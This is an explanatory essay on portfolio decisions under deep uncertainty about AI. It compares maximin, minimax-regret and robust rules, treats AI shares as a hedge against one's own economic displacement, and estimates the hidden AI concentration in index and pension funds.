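Some decision rules don't use probabilities, which makes them attractive under deep uncertainty. Suppose an investor divides $100 between AI shares and other shares, and considers three possible outcomes after ten years. In a bust, AI shares lose 70% and other shares gain 20%. With ordinary growth, AI shares gain 50% and other shares gain 60%. In an AI boom, AI shares rise sixfold and other shares gain nothing because AI companies take their business.

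| Share in AI | Bust | Ordinary growth | AI boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | $160 | $100 |
| 25% | $98 | $158 | $225 |
| 85% | $44 | $152 | $525 |
| 100% | $30 | $150 | $600 |

A very cautious investor might choose the portfolio with the best worst case, which has about 3% in AI shares and ends up worth at least $117. Holding none is slightly worse, because a few AI shares make up for what the other shares fail to earn in a boom.

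In *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), the statistician Leonard Savage proposed that people could instead minimize their largest regret, the gap between their result and the best they could have had. An investor with no AI shares would have a regret of $500 in a boom, and one with only AI shares would have a regret of $90 in a bust. Putting 85% in AI shares makes the largest regret as small as possible. This rule has the same weakness as scenario weighting, since the most extreme scenario on the list largely determines the answer. If the list includes a 20-fold rise in AI shares, the rule recommends 95%, however unlikely that rise is. Measuring regret as a percentage of the best possible result changes the answer in the original example from 85% to 53%.

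A third approach is to look for a choice that does tolerably well in every future. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) developed a version of it for long-term policy in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, comparing choices across many simulated futures. If the investor needs at least $90 in every future and at least $200 in a boom, any share from 20% to 33% in AI stocks meets both targets. The answer changes less when a more extreme boom is added, but it depends on the chosen targets, and the rule gives no way to choose between portfolios that meet them.

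There is some evidence that simple rules work well when estimates are poor. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 methods of calculating the best portfolio with dividing the money equally. None of the 14 consistently did better across seven datasets. For a portfolio of 25 assets, the standard method would need about 3,000 months of past returns to beat equal division, and investors have only a few years of data on the current AI boom.

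### AI shares as insurance against AI

In the example, AI shares do well in the future where other shares do badly, so a pessimist may want to own some. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) builds a model of share prices on this idea. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents wrote most of the paper from his outline.

In the model, there is a small chance each year that AI suddenly improves and the economy's total consumption rises by 50%. Most of the gains go to people with private stakes in AI companies. The typical household's share of consumption halves, so it consumes 25% less. An extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. Listed AI shares pay most when the household most needs money, because their dividends also rise to 3.2 times their old level, compared with 1.2 times for other shares.

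| Yearly chance of the jump | Chance that it causes extinction | Price of AI shares | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 times dividends | 9.8 times |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 times | 11.1 times |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 times | 13.3 times |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 times | 12.0 times |

The high price comes almost entirely from the household's fear of becoming poorer. If its consumption rose with the rest of the economy, then even with a 1% chance of the jump, the price of AI shares under the same equations would be only about nine times dividends, hardly more than that of other shares. So a high price for AI shares may mean that buyers expect AI to be powerful but don't expect to be better off.

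The model shows that this motive could matter, but not that it explains actual prices. Chen chose the figures for the jump and its effects, and the model's prices are far below those of the American market, where a dividend yield of 1.06% implies a price of about 94 times dividends. Chen also compares the model with the Nasdaq's rise relative to the S&P 500, but concedes that part of this rise came from growing profits.

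Of Dollars and Data's *How to Invest for a Post-AGI World* objects to the slogan "just own the damn robots" because share prices already reflect hopes for AI. Someone who buys AI shares as insurance may accept the high price, as people do with fire insurance, but should expect a lower average return for the risk.

The shares may also fail to pay when their owner most needs the money. They are worthless after extinction, so a higher chance of extinction lowers their price in the model. The company that replaces a worker may be private or may not exist yet. Most workers also own too few shares for the insurance to replace their wages. Someone who earns $60,000 a year and owns $20,000 of AI shares gains $44,000 if the shares rise to 3.2 times their value, which is less than one year's pay.

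A more direct form of insurance would pay out only if machines took most jobs. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this on the blog Overcoming Bias, estimating that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. That covers only one year's lost wages, so permanent job loss would cost far more to insure. One critic objected that people would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society, and Hanson replied that society would suffer less if more people had insurance. A reader of the blog asked why anyone should expect a payout if the owners of the machines took over the government. The reply was that owners of capital usually want property rights enforced. Investors in AI shares also depend on those rights being enforced, and a government might tax their gains heavily.

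### How much AI is in an index fund?

Many people who have never chosen an AI investment own AI shares through an index fund, which holds the companies in an index in proportion to their market value. At the end of 2025, the Magnificent Seven made up about a third of the S&P 500. Not all of their profits depend on AI, but other companies in the index, such as chipmakers and power suppliers, also depend on it.

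The number of companies in an index is a poor guide to how well it spreads risk. Suppose seven companies each make up 5% of an index, and 493 others share the rest equally. A common measure of diversification is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the index spreads risk about as well as 54 equal holdings. If the seven always rise and fall together, they count as one holding of 35%, and the figure drops to about eight. CFA Institute warns that AI companies may move more closely together when a new law or an economic shock affects them all, and suggests that investors set an explicit limit on the risk they take on AI.

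A pension fund can build up even more exposure without deciding to. The amounts in this example are hypothetical:

| Holding | Amount | Part that depends on AI |
|---|---|---|
| American share index | $50 million | $20 million |
| Corporate bonds | $30 million | $3 million |
| Venture funds | $10 million | $8 million |
| Property and infrastructure | $10 million | $3 million |
| Total | $100 million | $34 million |

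Bond indexes usually give the most weight to the largest borrowers, so their exposure to AI grows as hyperscalers sell more bonds. Share indexes can also add exposure automatically. The S&P 500 counts only shares available for public trading, so if Anthropic joined soon after listing, its weight would reflect the roughly 6% of its shares that the public had bought. As employees and early investors became free to sell, the weight would rise and index funds would have to buy more, whatever their managers thought of the price.

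An investor can avoid this by giving every company in the index the same weight. Seven companies would then make up 1.4% of a 500-company index. If their share prices halved and nothing else changed, the investor would lose 0.7%, compared with 17.5% if they made up 35%. But keeping the weights equal means regularly selling some of whatever has risen most. That can be costly, because *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (Bessembinder, 2018) found that the best-performing 4% of companies accounted for the American stock market's entire net gain over Treasury bills since 1926.

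Investors could also reduce the exposure by buying more shares in other developed countries, which AQR's forecasts slightly favour, though some Asian indexes also contain large chipmakers.
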